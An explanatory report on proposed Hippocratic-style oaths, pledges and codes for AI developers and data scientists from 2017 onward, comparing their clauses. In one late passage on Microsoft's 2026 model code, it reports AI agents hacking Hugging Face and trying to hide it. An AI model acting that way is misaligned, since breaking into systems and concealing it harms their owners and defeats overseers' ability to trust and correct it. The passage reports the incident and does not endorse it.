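# Proposals for a Hippocratic oath for AI developers and data scientists

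## What is the Hippocratic oath, and why did the tech industry want one in 2017 and 2018?

The Hippocratic oath is an ancient Greek promise about how a physician will treat patients and teachers. People also use the name loosely for the modern texts that medical students recite in its place. In 2017 and 2018, several people and organizations in and around the US technology industry proposed a similar oath for those who build artificial intelligence (AI) or work with data. Microsoft suggested the idea in a book, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote a text. The National Academies' *Envisioning the Data Science Discipline* (2018), a report on university teaching, included a draft oath for students, and a group of data scientists set out to write their own principles. Much of the idea's appeal came from the comparison with medicine.

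### The ancient text

Nobody knows who wrote the oath. It belongs to a collection of medical writings that followers of Hippocrates produced around 400 BC, according to Gamble, Holler and colleagues (2019), in *Is the Writing on the Wall for Current Medical Oaths?*

In the translation that the National Library of Medicine publishes, the new physician first swears by Apollo, Asclepius and other healing gods. He then promises to honor his teacher like a parent, meet his teacher's needs, and teach his teacher's sons medicine without a fee. He will teach medicine only to his own sons, his teacher's sons and students who have sworn the same oath. This opening reads more like an apprenticeship contract than a statement of medical ethics. The Library suggests this may be because the oath dates from the time when the founding medical families began to train outsiders and wanted their loyalty.

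The physician next makes promises about his patients. He will use diet for their benefit. He will not give anyone a lethal drug, even on request, or give a woman a pessary to cause an abortion. He will leave surgery to those trained in it. He will not seduce anyone, free or enslaved, in the houses he visits, and he will keep what he learns there secret. He ends by asking to enjoy his life, his art and the respect of all men if he keeps the oath, and to suffer the opposite if he breaks it.

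The Hippocratic oath does not contain the phrase "First, do no harm". Its closest wording is a promise to do patients "no harm or injustice", in the same sentence as the promise about diet. Most people in technology nonetheless had the more famous phrase in mind. Wired's *Should Data Scientists Adhere to a Hippocratic Oath?*, which reported on Microsoft's book in February 2018, used that exact phrase to describe the physicians' pledge.

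### Lasagna's version of 1964

The tech drafters mostly worked from a much newer text, which the American clinical pharmacologist Louis Lasagna wrote in 1964. PBS's *The Hippocratic Oath Today*, which prints it in full, credits him as a dean at Tufts University. However, he was at Johns Hopkins until 1970 and did not join Tufts until 1984, according to the biography with the University of Rochester's *Louis C. Lasagna papers*.

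Etzioni and the National Academies committee both followed Lasagna's structure closely, so his clauses are worth setting out in order. The physician promises:

1. to fulfill the covenant "to the best of my ability and judgment";
2. to respect the scientific gains of earlier physicians and share knowledge with those who follow;
3. to apply every measure the sick require, while avoiding both overtreatment and "therapeutic nihilism", the belief that treatment is useless;
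4. to remember that medicine is an art as well as a science, and that warmth and sympathy may outweigh the knife or the drug;
5. to admit ignorance without shame and call in colleagues who have the missing skill;
6. to respect patients' privacy, to tread with care in matters of life and death, and not to "play at God";
7. to remember that the patient is a human being and not a fever chart, and that illness may also hurt a family and its finances;
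8. to prevent disease where possible, since prevention is preferable to cure;
9. to remember that a physician remains a member of society, with obligations to all other people.

The oath ends with a wish that physicians who keep it will enjoy life and art, be respected while they live and be remembered with affection after they die.

Lasagna dropped the gods, the duties to the teacher's household, the curse on oath-breakers and every specific prohibition, including those on abortion, surgery and sex with patients. The ancient physician swore never to give a deadly drug, whereas Lasagna's concedes that taking a life may be within a doctor's power and promises humility about it. Lasagna also dropped the word "harm", which is odd for a text that tech writers took up under the slogan "do no harm".

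The remaining text describes attitudes more than acts. Five of its sentences begin with "I will remember" or "I will respect". This makes the oath easy to adapt, because a drafter can replace "patients" with "data subjects" and keep the rest. It also makes it hard for an outsider to show that someone has broken the oath.

### What medical schools use today

Writers on AI oaths, such as D'Agostino (2022) in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, often repeat a claim from the National Library of Medicine that most modern medical schools do not require the Hippocratic oath. PBS reports that nearly all US schools now administer an oath. The two statements are compatible because they concern different texts. *The solemn truth about medical oaths*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, reports that nearly every US medical graduation includes a public promise, but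 no student recites the ancient original.

The use of oaths in medical schools is more recent than its reputation suggests. Gamble and colleagues reviewed six surveys of North American schools. In the first, from 1928, only 14 of the 74 schools that replied (19 percent) used an oath, though PBS puts the share that year at 24 percent. By 2009 the practice was close to universal. Crawshaw, Foster and colleagues wrote to the deans of 147 US and Canadian schools that year, and all 135 who replied said their school used an oath (*The uses of medical oaths in the twenty-first century*, 2016).

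It is harder to establish which oath schools use. In the 2009 survey, 33.3 percent of schools reported a "modified" Hippocratic oath and 11.1 percent the unmodified one. Another 15.6 percent used the Declaration of Geneva, which the World Medical Association wrote in 1948 in response to the crimes of Nazi doctors. More than a quarter did not specify. Crawshaw and colleagues take "modified" to mean Lasagna's text, but that cannot be true of every survey, because 21.7 percent of schools already reported a modified oath in 1959, five years before he wrote his. Gamble and colleagues list Lasagna's oath separately and count it at just four, five and two schools in the surveys of 1989, 1993 and 2000. Those counts may miss schools that reported his text as "Hippocratic", but a third of all schools still looks too high an estimate for its use.

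Deans' labels for their schools' oaths are unreliable. In the 1993 survey, 74 schools claimed to use the Hippocratic oath, but when the researchers read the texts, they found the original at only one of them. A fuller collection of oaths from 2014 and 2015 covered 150 of the 153 US and Canadian schools. According to BioEdge's *Promises to keep* (2025), 54.7 percent used some variant of the Hippocratic oath and 14.9 percent used only oaths that students had written. No school had a student-written oath in 1989.

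Steven Scheinman, who reviewed 105 oaths with his colleagues, told AAMC that no element appeared in all of them, though confidentiality, avoiding harm, respect for teachers and the integrity of the profession each appeared in most. The only evidence for the summer of 2026 is an informal sample in an opinion article, *Med Schools Are Over Their Politics Fever*. Satel (2026) found new students at Penn State reciting Lasagna's text and students at Emory reciting something close to the ancient one, without the reference to Apollo.

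British medical schools are less uniform. *Use of the Hippocratic or other professional oaths in UK medical schools*, a 2017 survey, found that 19 of the 27 schools that responded required a version of the oath at graduation, and three more invited students to say one. Cambridge thought an oath inappropriate, and its graduates instead affirmed the "Duties of a Doctor", a set of standards from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors.

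### Oath, code, checklist and license

Cambridge had replaced an oath with a code of ethics. The proposals for AI often don't distinguish between oaths and codes, which differ in whom they bind, how often they apply and what happens when someone breaks them.

| | Whom it binds | How often it applies | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath | The person who swears it | Once, or at a few ceremonies | Usually nothing beyond shame |
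| Code of ethics | Members of the body or community that adopts it | At all times, though members may consult it rarely | The body may discipline or expel the member |
| Checklist | The team on a project | At every project or release | A gap on the record; the employer decides whether to hold the release |
| License | Everyone who does the work | Continuously, from admission onward | Loss of the right to do the work |

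*Medical commencement oaths*, an article in an Australian medical journal, defines an oath as "a solemn promise made on a solemn occasion". Swearing it publicly is supposed to turn graduates into a moral community. *The Use and Relevance of the Hippocratic Oath in 2015* (Dossabhoy, Feng and Desai, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of 67 US medical schools, 59 of which had students swear an oath more than once during their training, typically when they received their white coats and again at graduation. PBS reports that fewer than half of modern oaths hold the taker accountable for keeping them. Doctors who harm patients can lose their licenses or face malpractice suits, but those sanctions come from regulators and courts and would exist without an oath.

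AI developers have codes of ethics but don't need a license to work, so a programmer who breaks a professional society's code can resign from the society and keep programming. The Association for Computing Machinery, one such society, has a code that tells computing professionals to avoid harm and be honest. D'Agostino points out that such standards are not oaths, and that pledges on particular issues, such as autonomous weapons, are voluntary.

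Checklists come from surgery and aviation, where the problem is more that people forget steps than that they lack principles. In O'Reilly's *Of oaths and checklists*, the data scientists DJ Patil and Hilary Mason and the editor Mike Loukides complained that oaths are "one-shots". They offered 13 questions for a team to work through whenever it releases software, including whether the team has tested for different error rates across groups of users and whether it can shut the product down if the product behaves badly. A team can still tick a box after sloppy work, but it has then stated on record that the work was done.

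An oath can carry real penalties if it is made a condition of employment or of a professional license. The lawyer John Frank Weaver suggested both in *Everything Is Not Terminator* (Weaver, 2020), because AI developers, unlike doctors, don't all pass through a school where they could take an oath. Employers would put the oath in their staff handbooks, whose terms typically become conditions of employment, and any future license for AI work would require it. But the employer would then enforce the handbook oath, and it may well be the party that wants the questionable product built. *Oaths and the ethics of automated data* similarly argues that a data science oath would mostly penalize workers and spare the companies that profit from the data.

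### Earlier oaths outside medicine

Engineers borrowed from doctors before the tech industry did. Since the 1920s, Canadian engineers have had a ceremony called the Ritual of the Calling of an Engineer, with words by Rudyard Kipling. According to the teaching blog Teach Data Science, the ceremony is meant to make young engineers conscious of their profession and to remind older engineers of their duty to support the younger ones. The National Academies committee cited it alongside the medical oath as a model.

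In 2004, Phillip Laplante, a professor of software engineering at Penn State, proposed a pledge for software developers, which Weaver reprints. Laplante adapted it from the Nightingale Pledge, the nurses' counterpart to the Hippocratic oath. Developers who take it promise to do no harm "to the software entrusted to me", to avoid any tool they do not fully understand, and to serve "the welfare of the project". The pledge puts the software in the patient's place and mentions stakeholders, but it leaves out members of the public whom the software might injure. This omission is the biggest difference between Laplante's pledge and the later AI oaths.

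After the 2008 financial crisis, Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott, who worked in mathematical finance, wrote a Modelers' Hippocratic Oath for people who build financial models. In a passage quoted in *The Ethical Data Scientist* (Durusau, 2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil praised the oath as a good list of a modeler's responsibilities but called the moment that produced it "short-lived". O'Neil later proposed an oath for data scientists, and *To work for society, data scientists need a hippocratic oath with teeth* (Upchurch) credits that proposal with prompting many other initiatives.

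### The events of 2017 and 2018

By then, people were already worried about two problems. The first was bias in algorithms that make or guide decisions about people. US courts had begun to use software that scores how likely a defendant is to offend again, and critics argued that the scores were unfair to some groups. The second was disinformation, above all the Russian campaigns around the 2016 presidential election, which spread through social networks and the advertising tools that data scientists had built. That February, Eubanks (2018) wrote in *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science* that data science was having a "slow-burn ethical crisis". She pointed to bots and fake news in elections, algorithms in place of bail hearings, and biased risk scores in sentencing.

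Her post followed a meeting in San Francisco on February 6, 2018, where dozens of data scientists from companies, governments and nonprofits began to draft a code of ethics. Wired described a general feeling in the room that a code was overdue. Patil, who had been chief data scientist of the United States under President Obama, told the magazine that people working on technology needed the power to say "Hold on, this isn't right". The medical oath is mainly a promise to patients, whereas Patil wanted something employees could cite when objecting to their employer. In its book, published the month before, Microsoft had suggested that it "could make sense" to bind coders to a pledge like the physicians'.

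In early March 2018, news broke that Google was helping to identify objects in drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to bring more AI into warfare. Some Google employees were reportedly shocked. Etzioni published his oath in the middle of the month. Within days, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, and reporters revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, urged others in the field not to work for Facebook.

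That same week, the technology news site VentureBeat connected these events and called an oath for AI practitioners a "low-tech potential starting point". It argued in its newsletter that saying "I just write the code" was no longer enough.

Microsoft and the data scientists had both taken up the idea of an oath before the scandals of March, but the scandals changed what people wanted it to cover. In February people had discussed biased scores, targeted advertising and disinformation. By late March VentureBeat was suggesting a line as blunt as "don't make AI that kills people".

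## What did the proposed oaths ask AI developers and data scientists to swear?

Microsoft raised the idea of an oath in January 2018 but does not seem to have written one. Oren Etzioni and the National Academies committee each wrote one, adapting Lasagna's medical oath. People who take either oath swear to act with care and humility and to pay attention to bias, but neither oath includes a promise to refuse any particular kind of work.

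### Microsoft's suggestion

Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018) devotes two sentences to a Hippocratic oath for coders, both in the foreword by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Harry Shum, who ran its AI and research group. Smith and Shum call it "a safe bet" that programmers will have to study ethics. They say more cautiously that an oath like the one doctors have "could make sense" for coders.

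The foreword then turns to law, which interested Smith and Shum more. They expected AI law to grow as privacy law had. In 1998 it was hard to find a full-time privacy lawyer, and by 2018 the field's main professional association had over 20,000 members. But they thought governments would be well placed to write rules for everyone only after the technology had matured, people had agreed on principles, and developers had worked out good practices, in that order. They guessed that this would take more than a couple of years but less than two decades. Meanwhile, they offered six principles: AI systems should be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable.

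Smith and Shum rejected the view that principles and good practices would be enough, calling it "unrealistic and even misguided". They argued that some people will use any new technology to cause harm, as criminals did with the postal service and the telegraph. The same argument counts against relying on an oath, because a person who plans to commit fraud with AI won't mind breaking a promise. Smith and Shum didn't draw that conclusion, but it may be why they gave the oath so little space. Their blog post launching the book, also titled *The Future Computed*, lists all six principles but doesn't mention the oath.

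Smith's wording on the oath briefly became firmer in 2018. On March 2 he was still asking what it would mean to create an oath for AI developers, according to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, Princeton CITP's live blog of his talk at the university. In Singapore that year, he said "we have started to call for" an oath for coders because the six principles "don't quite do everything" the world would need, according to Microsoft's *Technology, ethics and the law*. The people who design AI systems would promise to ensure that AI does no harm. By July, at a conference in Hong Kong, he described the oath as something that university students and professors were trying to create. He concluded there that "only one way" existed to assure everyone of ethical AI, "a new generation of laws", according to Microsoft's *5 takeaways from Brad Smith’s speech at the RISE conference*.

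None of these accounts mentions a Microsoft draft. In Singapore, Smith said that students around the world were designing their own versions and that this was what the world needed, so the company appears to have left the writing to others. He saw an oath as an addition to law, and he said in all three speeches that with ethics alone, only ethical people will build AI ethically.

### Two rewritings of Lasagna's oath

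Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Seattle research institute, published his oath on the news site TechCrunch in March 2018. He argued that power over life and death had once been concentrated among doctors and that the builders of AI software now shared it. He found the idea in Smith and Shum's book, VentureBeat reported, and suggested that universities require students to recite the oath before they graduate. That requirement would have missed everyone already working in AI. The wording here comes from John Frank Weaver's 2020 column in *The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law*, which reprints the oath.

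The National Academies committee had by then published a first version of its Data Science Oath in an interim report on undergraduate teaching. It described the text as a preliminary form of a possible pledge for "future data scientists" and asked for public comments. The committee did not say when the oath should be sworn, but it probably had graduation in mind, since it cited the Canadian engineers' ceremony for graduates as a model. A revised version appeared in May in an appendix to the final report, the National Academies' *Data Science for Undergraduates* (2018). The University of Guelph's textbook chapter *Ethics & Do No Harm* quotes that version in full.

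The table compares Etzioni's oath and the final Data Science Oath with Lasagna's.

| Lasagna's medical oath | Etzioni's oath | Data Science Oath, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Respect the gains of earlier physicians and share knowledge | Kept, for scientists and engineers | Kept, for data scientists |
| Do all that the sick require, avoiding overtreatment and therapeutic nihilism | Do all that benefits humanity, avoiding over-optimism and uninformed pessimism | Do all that benefits society, avoiding misrepresentation of data and results |
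| Warmth and sympathy may outweigh the knife or the drug | Human concerns outweigh technological ones | Consistency, candor and compassion should outweigh an algorithm's precision |
| Admit ignorance and call in colleagues | Dropped | Kept |
| Respect patients' privacy | Respect the privacy of humans | Respect the privacy of data subjects |
| Take care in matters of life and death, and do not play God | Kept, and the technology must not play God either | Be humble about the power to do harm; death and God dropped |
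| Treat a human being, not a fever chart | Remember the human beings behind the "dry data" | Remember that data represent real people, and consider inequality, poverty and algorithmic bias |
| Prevent disease | "My AI will prevent harm whenever it can" | Dropped |
| Remain a member of society | Kept | Kept |
| Wish for a happy and respected life | Dropped | Kept, as a wish for "vitality and virtuosity" |
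| No equivalent | Consider the effect on fairness; AI will collaborate with people and not supplant them | Personalize where appropriate, but look for fair treatment and nondiscrimination |

Etzioni's most specific addition is the clause on fairness. The practitioner promises to consider whether the work could perpetuate old biases, because a system extrapolates blindly from past data, and whether it could create new conditions that increase inequality. As an example of the first effect, if the police have arrested one group more heavily in the past, software that scores defendants and learns from arrest records will tend to rate that group as riskier. The practitioner promises only to "consider" these effects, so a developer who thinks about the bias and releases the software anyway has kept the oath.

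Surprisingly, Etzioni dropped the promise to say "I know not". People who build systems they can't fully explain seem to need that promise at least as much as doctors do. He mentions the limitations of AI only in the clause on life and death.

Some of the clauses Etzioni kept from Lasagna's oath fit AI work badly. Lasagna's physician owes treatment to the sick, usually to one patient who can describe the problem and refuse the cure, but Etzioni's practitioner has the same duty to humanity, whose members want different things and can't be consulted. In the privacy clause, Lasagna's physician promises not to pass on the secrets patients tell in order to get help. Etzioni changed these secrets to personal data that people have "not disclosed to AI systems so that the world may know". But many people whose data go into an AI system never disclosed anything to it. They posted a photograph or bought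 something, and a company collected the record. A rule about consent would be the obvious protection for them, but neither Etzioni nor the committee included one.

### From "I" to "My AI"

Most of Etzioni's oath is in the first person, but two clauses have "My AI" as their subject. They promise that the practitioner's AI will prevent harm whenever it can and will "seek to collaborate with people" instead of taking over the human role. In Lasagna's oath, "I will prevent disease whenever I can" is a promise about the physician's own efforts.

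A promise about how software will behave is more like a product guarantee. It is stricter in one way, because the developer breaks it if the software causes harm it could have prevented, however careful the work was. But "whenever it can" weakens the guarantee, because the developer largely decides what the software can do. A developer who left out any means of detecting harm would technically keep the promise, because the software would then be unable to prevent it.

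The words "my AI" also suggest a single maker who stays in charge of the product. Large systems usually have many developers, and customers may use them in ways that none of the developers chose. The oath does not specify whose promise is broken in that case.

The clause about supplanting people is the only one that concerns employment. Taken literally, it would rule out much commercial automation, such as software that a company buys to close a call center. Etzioni may have meant only that people should keep the important decisions. The wording allows both readings, which would lead a developer to very different conclusions about which projects to accept.

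### What the Academies changed

When it revised the oath, the committee mostly removed phrases that made sense only for doctors. The interim text's reason for protecting privacy was that data subjects' "problems" are not disclosed for the world to know, and the final text changed "problems" to "data". The committee also changed "to save life" to "to do good" in the clause "If it is given to me to save life with my analyses". The closing wish was originally for the joy of helping "those who seek my help" and is now for the joy of helping those who can benefit from the work. This is more accurate, since people seldom go to a data scientist for help as they go to a doctor.

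The most substantial change was to the "twin traps", which were "data-fishing and analytic nihilism" in the interim version. Data-fishing means searching a data set for patterns until one turns up by chance, then reporting it as a finding. Analytic nihilism is presumably the belief that analysis is useless, by analogy with Lasagna's phrase. The final version replaced both with a promise to avoid "misrepresentations of data and analysis results". The new wording is broader, and a colleague can check whether the promise was kept by comparing the results with the data. But it dropped the warning against data-fishing, one of the few bad practices specific to the profession that the oath had named.

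In their final report, the National Academies described both the medical oath and their own as necessary but not sufficient. They hoped their oath would provoke discussion, and they pointed readers to other codes then in development, including the Community Principles on Ethical Data Sharing.

At Guelph, the oath has become a discussion exercise. It appears in the chapter under the question "is this sufficient?", and students discuss what they would add or remove. The chapter also describes an earlier class that was designing a tool for a local health agency to collect data on tick bites. The students searched Google for pictures of the rash that some bites leave, and the first few pages of results showed no people of color. A tool with only those pictures would have served some patients worse than others. The students meant no harm but hadn't thought much about the pictures. The oath's clause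 on disparities could help in such a case if someone remembers it while choosing the pictures.

### Weaver's alternative

Weaver thought that the existing oaths had "significant issues". Laplante's 2004 pledge was not written with AI in mind, and Etzioni had followed the medical oath so closely that some of the language suited doctors better than developers. Weaver also criticized a contract that The Academy.ai, a school in Barcelona, had its AI students sign, promising to use AI for the benefit of humanity "at all costs" and to "disobey unjust requests". He thought this was more altruistic than was realistic, or perhaps even desirable, in the profession.

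His own oath applies to people who develop AI that can make "qualitative decisions" without human input. They promise to:

1. consider the impact of their work on people;
2. put those people ahead of technological achievement;
3. respect others in the field whose work has contributed to theirs;
4. be inventive;
5. understand how their work functions, "in all ways";
6. be able to explain how it functions and how it produces any particular output;
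7. work to reduce its harmful effects;
8. remember that people's personal information should be used only in ways they have consented to;
9. do their best to remove bias, in order to reduce inequality;
10. remember that they and their work owe society consideration, hard work and kindness.

Weaver's wording is clearer than Etzioni's. He used "my work" throughout to convey that the AI is separate from its developers but that they own it, which avoids the problem with "My AI". He also added consent.

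Points 5 and 6 are much stricter than the rest, and few developers could keep them. Weaver observed that AI developers often build black boxes whose outputs they "cannot always explain". Anyone who kept his oath would have to stop building such systems, which include most modern AI, though he probably didn't intend this. Point 4 is hardly an ethical duty, and inventiveness may help a developer do more damage.

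### An engineer and the drone footage

Suppose an employer asks an engineer to build software that recognizes vehicles, buildings and people in military drone footage, as Google did for Project Maven. Analysts will check what the software marks, and officers may use the results to choose targets. The engineer has sworn Etzioni's oath and wants to know whether it allows her to do the work.

The promise to share knowledge is awkward because the project is probably secret, but that would be a strange reason to refuse the job. The promise to benefit humanity requires her to judge whether the project does more good than harm. She could decide that it does, since better recognition may spare civilians, or that it doesn't, since it makes strikes easier to carry out. Avoiding over-optimism means she must be frank about how often the software is wrong. Putting human concerns above technological ones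 means she can't take the job merely because the problem is interesting.

The clause on life and death fits her case best, and it permits the work. In it, Etzioni accepts that AI may have the power to take a life and asks for "great humbleness" about that power. The engineer would have to test the software thoroughly and tell the military where it fails. She must also not let her technology play God, which she could take to forbid a system that selects its own targets. Software that marks objects for an analyst would probably be allowed. It would also satisfy the promise not to supplant people, at least while the analysts keep their jobs.

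Respect for privacy is hard to apply to people whom a drone films without their knowledge. The fairness clause is more practical, because the developer can apply it by checking whether the software mistakes civilians for fighters more often in some places than in others, for example because most of the training footage came from one country. The last two clauses require her to remember that the shapes on the screen are people with families, and that she has obligations to "all my fellow human beings", including the people under the drone as well as her own country's soldiers.

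If a developer who has sworn the oath wants to refuse to work on software that helps aim missiles, her best ground is the promise that her AI will prevent harm whenever it can. The software does not prevent harm to the person the missile hits. Her employer can answer that it prevents harm to bystanders and troops, and nothing in the oath settles the argument.

The Data Science Oath would not stop her either. It requires her to report her error rates honestly, call in experts when she lacks the knowledge, seek fair treatment and weigh unintended consequences. Her analyses must also "help make better decisions", but an officer would say that a more accurate strike is a better decision.

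Weaver's oath comes closer to blocking the drone project, because the engineer would have to explain why the software marked a particular truck as a military vehicle, and with a modern neural network she often couldn't. It would also require consent from the people in the footage, who haven't given it. A developer of shopping recommendations would face much the same two objections, and neither addresses the killing, which is what is troubling about the drone. Under the Barcelona contract, she must disobey unjust requests, but she has to decide for herself which requests are unjust.

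VentureBeat's suggested rule, "don't make AI that kills people", is more direct, but her employer could reply that an officer orders the strike and the software only marks objects. The ancient physician's promise never to give a lethal drug, even on request, is a better model because it specifies the act and covers requests for it. The engineer's equivalent would be a promise not to build software for choosing military targets, even if her employer asks. That would settle the case, but it would lose the support of developers who think their country's armed forces should have good software. A drafter who wants a whole profession to swear the same words therefore has a reason to stay vague.

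### Microsoft's 2026 code for its models

Microsoft eventually wrote a code of conduct for its AI models rather than for the people who make them. On September 14, 2026, it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which covers the models that the company builds itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in a Reuters interview carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). He said that after six weeks of public consultation, "it's going to be used to train the models that we build". The code isn't an oath for the models either, because an oath needs someone who can make a promise, and Microsoft says in the draft that its AI is "not conscious".

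Unlike the 2018 oaths, the draft lists forbidden acts. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes red lines that neither users nor the businesses deploying a model can override. The models must not assist a cyberattack, such as by writing exploit code, or help anyone with weapons of mass destruction. They must not make malicious deepfakes, evade human oversight, or resist correction or shutdown by authorized people. When a model delegates work to other AI agents, those agents must follow limits at least as strict.

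Microsoft can test some of these rules by asking a model for exploit code, but nobody can test in that way whether an engineer has remembered that data represent people. The worry behind the draft also differs from the one in 2018, when Smith was mainly concerned with people who would misuse AI. Suleyman pointed instead to an incident in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done.

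This code would give the engineer with the drone footage little help in declining the work. The red lines that Gibson lists all limit what a model may do, and none covers object recognition for the military, so she could not cite them. Microsoft plans to use the final version of the code to guide how it develops its models from 2027.

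## What became of the data scientists' plan for an oath of their own?

The data scientists wrote a pledge, but there is no evidence that much of the profession signed it. In September 2017 they set out to draft principles. They had dozens by February 2018 and had reduced them to five general commitments by August. The project seems to have become inactive after 2019. By then DJ Patil, its best-known supporter, had argued that data teams needed checklists more than oaths.

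### The launch in New York

Three organizations announced the Community Principles on Ethical Data Sharing on September 24, 2017, at the Data for Good Exchange, a conference Bloomberg hosted at its New York headquarters. They were Bloomberg, the financial data company; BrightHive, which built data-sharing systems for social services; and Data for Democracy, a volunteer collective that had started online the previous December. Natalie Evans Harris, BrightHive's chief operating officer and a former White House adviser, said that physicians have a Hippocratic oath and that data scientists would need something similar "as we professionalize as a community", according to Bloomberg's *Data scientists to develop their own version of the ‘Hippocratic Oath’* (2017).

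Bloomberg expected the principles to influence individual data scientists, who would then change their institutions "from the bottom up", according to a passage in LittleSis' *BrightHive is/was a member of Data For Good Exchange*. It was less clear how firmly the text would bind those individuals. In Bloomberg's *Q&A About Data Science Code of Ethics With Lilian Huang* (2017), Huang, who led the ethics work at Data for Democracy, spoke of obligations that data scientists should "consent to upholding", which would be close to an oath. She then added "or at least, some values and priorities that they can consider", which is closer to advice.

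Early discussions had produced five areas of concern:

- the data itself, including how people collect, store and share it, and the bias it contains;
- the choice of questions, and cooperation with people already working on them;
- algorithms and models, including bias and the responsible use of black boxes;
- products and applications, including responsibility for how others use one's research;
- the community, which should be inclusive.

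Bloomberg reported that more than 2,000 data scientists had taken part, which is probably too high. According to Data for Democracy's *Code of Ethics*, the organizers posted questions on Slack and Twitter and gathered feedback from "our 2,000-plus members", but 2,000 was roughly the size of the whole collective. According to a later biography of Evans Harris in Beeck Center's *Past Fellows*, the community around the principles had just over 1,200 active members.

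The organizers also hoped to survey 100,000 data scientists. They don't seem to have published any such survey.

### The drafts of February 2018

Volunteers wrote the first draft in groups, one for each of seven topics: bias, privacy and security, transparency, diversity of thought, responsible communication, provenance (the record of where data came from), and the questions to ask in a project. They presented it at the San Francisco meeting of February 6, 2018. Patil, who spoke there, called the meeting the field's "Constitutional Convention". Green (2018) recalled in *Community Principles on Ethical Data Sharing Presented at Bloomberg’s Data for Good* that hundreds of people followed online and could comment through Slack.

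Patil had also published his own call for a code, in which he appealed to the Hippocratic oath. The data scientist Schaun Wheeler replied in a HackerNoon article, *On the difficulty of creating a data science code of ethics*, that codes are "just words" unless someone can punish people who ignore them. He doubted that any data science community was cohesive enough to enforce rules on its members.

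In *Is there a data science code of ethics?*, an undated interview, Patil saw some of the same limits in medicine. He pointed out that a hospital's administrators may not have taken the doctors' oath and might be quite willing to sell patients' data. He added that when a doctor breaks the oath, action often comes too late.

Many of the draft principles were first-person promises, and some were much more specific than anything in Etzioni's oath. The privacy group alone wrote 24 principles, which Evans Harris listed in full in *Defining Responsible Data Practices*, a set of slides from 2018. Data scientists would get consent for everything they collected. After a breach, they would tell the people affected what had leaked. They would not identify people in an anonymous data set and publish the result just to show that it was possible.

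The group on questions went further and promised not to use data "for an aim likely to harm people's health, liberty, or wellbeing". This would probably have settled the case of the engineer with the drone footage, since software that helps choose military targets has such an aim. It would also have ruled out much work that most people accept. For example, a police analyst who helps catch a burglar uses data to take away someone's liberty.

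At least one draft principle was a mistake. To reduce bias, data scientists would remove data on race, gender, disability and religion "where possible". But a model can often infer race from other variables, such as an address, so removing race from the data may leave the bias in place. Removing it also makes it harder to check whether the model is wrong more often about one group than another. Patil, Mason and Loukides (2018), in *Data's day of reckoning*, described a job interview question in which the candidate must evaluate people without using race, discovers that other variables are a proxy for it, and has to explain what to do next.

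### From dozens of promises to five

The organizers first merged the drafts into ten aims. They also renamed the project, which became the Global Data Ethics Project, and by August 2018 they had a shorter text for people to sign, the Global Data Ethics Pledge. It appears in Data for Democracy's *Code of Ethics* (2018), a page on the project's wiki. Signers commit to:

1. fairness, by making an effort to understand, mitigate and communicate bias;
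2. openness, through humility, transparent practices and community engagement;
3. reliability, by learning what is in their data and where it came from, and helping later users to know it too;
4. trust, by using data in ways that "maximize the informed participation of people around the world";
5. social benefit, by putting people before data and considering the effects of their work on communities, other living beings and ecosystems.

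The promises became weaker at each stage.

| | Working groups' drafts | Ten merged aims | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Get consent for all data collected | "Consider (if not collect)" consent | Not mentioned |
| Harm | Do not use data for an aim likely to harm people | Work to increase benefit and prevent harm | Take responsibility for minimizing harm |
| Anonymous data | Do not try to identify people | Make a "best effort" to protect them | Not mentioned |
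| Bias | Remove data on race and similar traits where possible; check training data | Acknowledge and mitigate unfair bias | Understand, mitigate and communicate bias |
| Wrongdoing by others | Take "reasonable measures" on learning of it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The change on bias was arguably an improvement, since it removed the bad rule about deleting data. Dropping the clause on wrongdoing is harder to defend. Patil had wanted a text that employees could cite when they objected to a project, and this promise came closest to requiring them to object.

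The organizers probably cut the text to make it easier to sign. They wanted the pledge to become "the industry's most widely adopted framework" for data ethics, and they invited people to become "a data defender for life". A strict rule on consent would have excluded many of those people, including researchers who work with old government records.

### How many people signed?

Neither Bloomberg nor Data for Democracy seems to have published a count of signatures for the Community Principles. In March 2019, ADTmag's *Open Source Project Fosters Data Teamwork Best Practices* (2019) reported 1,728 signatories to the Manifesto for Data Practices, a separate text on how data teams should work. Readers could mistake that figure for the missing count because the manifesto's website also hosted the principles.

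The pledge's organizers planned to do more than collect individual signatures. Global Data Ethics Pledge's *Working Groups*, a plan for 2018 and 2019, includes a catalog of checklists and case studies, a group to examine non-Western ethics, and a campaign to build support inside companies, which might appoint an "Ethical Data Compliance Officer". On the Women in Data Science podcast, Evans Harris said companies were adapting the code to their own businesses and publicizing the resulting practices. This may be real influence, but a company that adapts a pledge also chooses which parts to keep. Evans Harris also wanted penalties for companies that broke their commitments, which the pledge could not provide.

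The last sign of activity is from 2019, when the organizers marked the project's second anniversary in Bloomberg's *Why We Need Community-Driven Tech Ethics* (2019). In a Wall Street Journal item that September, excerpted by Ethical Psychology (2019), Patil was still calling for a code of ethics for technology and data science, so he apparently didn't think the pledge had met the need. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Data for Democracy* (2021), a directory entry, lists the collective as inactive and gives 2019 as its closing year.

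Evans Harris became Maryland's chief data officer in May 2024 and still counts the principles among her proudest achievements. "I didn't write a word of that code of ethics", she said in the Beeck Center's profile *Natalie Evans Harris' Journey from NSA to Transformative Public Sector Leadership*, but she had guided the people who did. The profile refers to the Global Data Ethics Project in the present tense but describes no recent work by it.

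### Who was missing from the drafting?

The organizers' slogan was "by data scientists, for data scientists". They interpreted this broadly at first and invited students, activists and anyone who used data. But their idea of people who "interact with data" did not include the people whom the data described, such as a family that loses its benefits because of a risk score.

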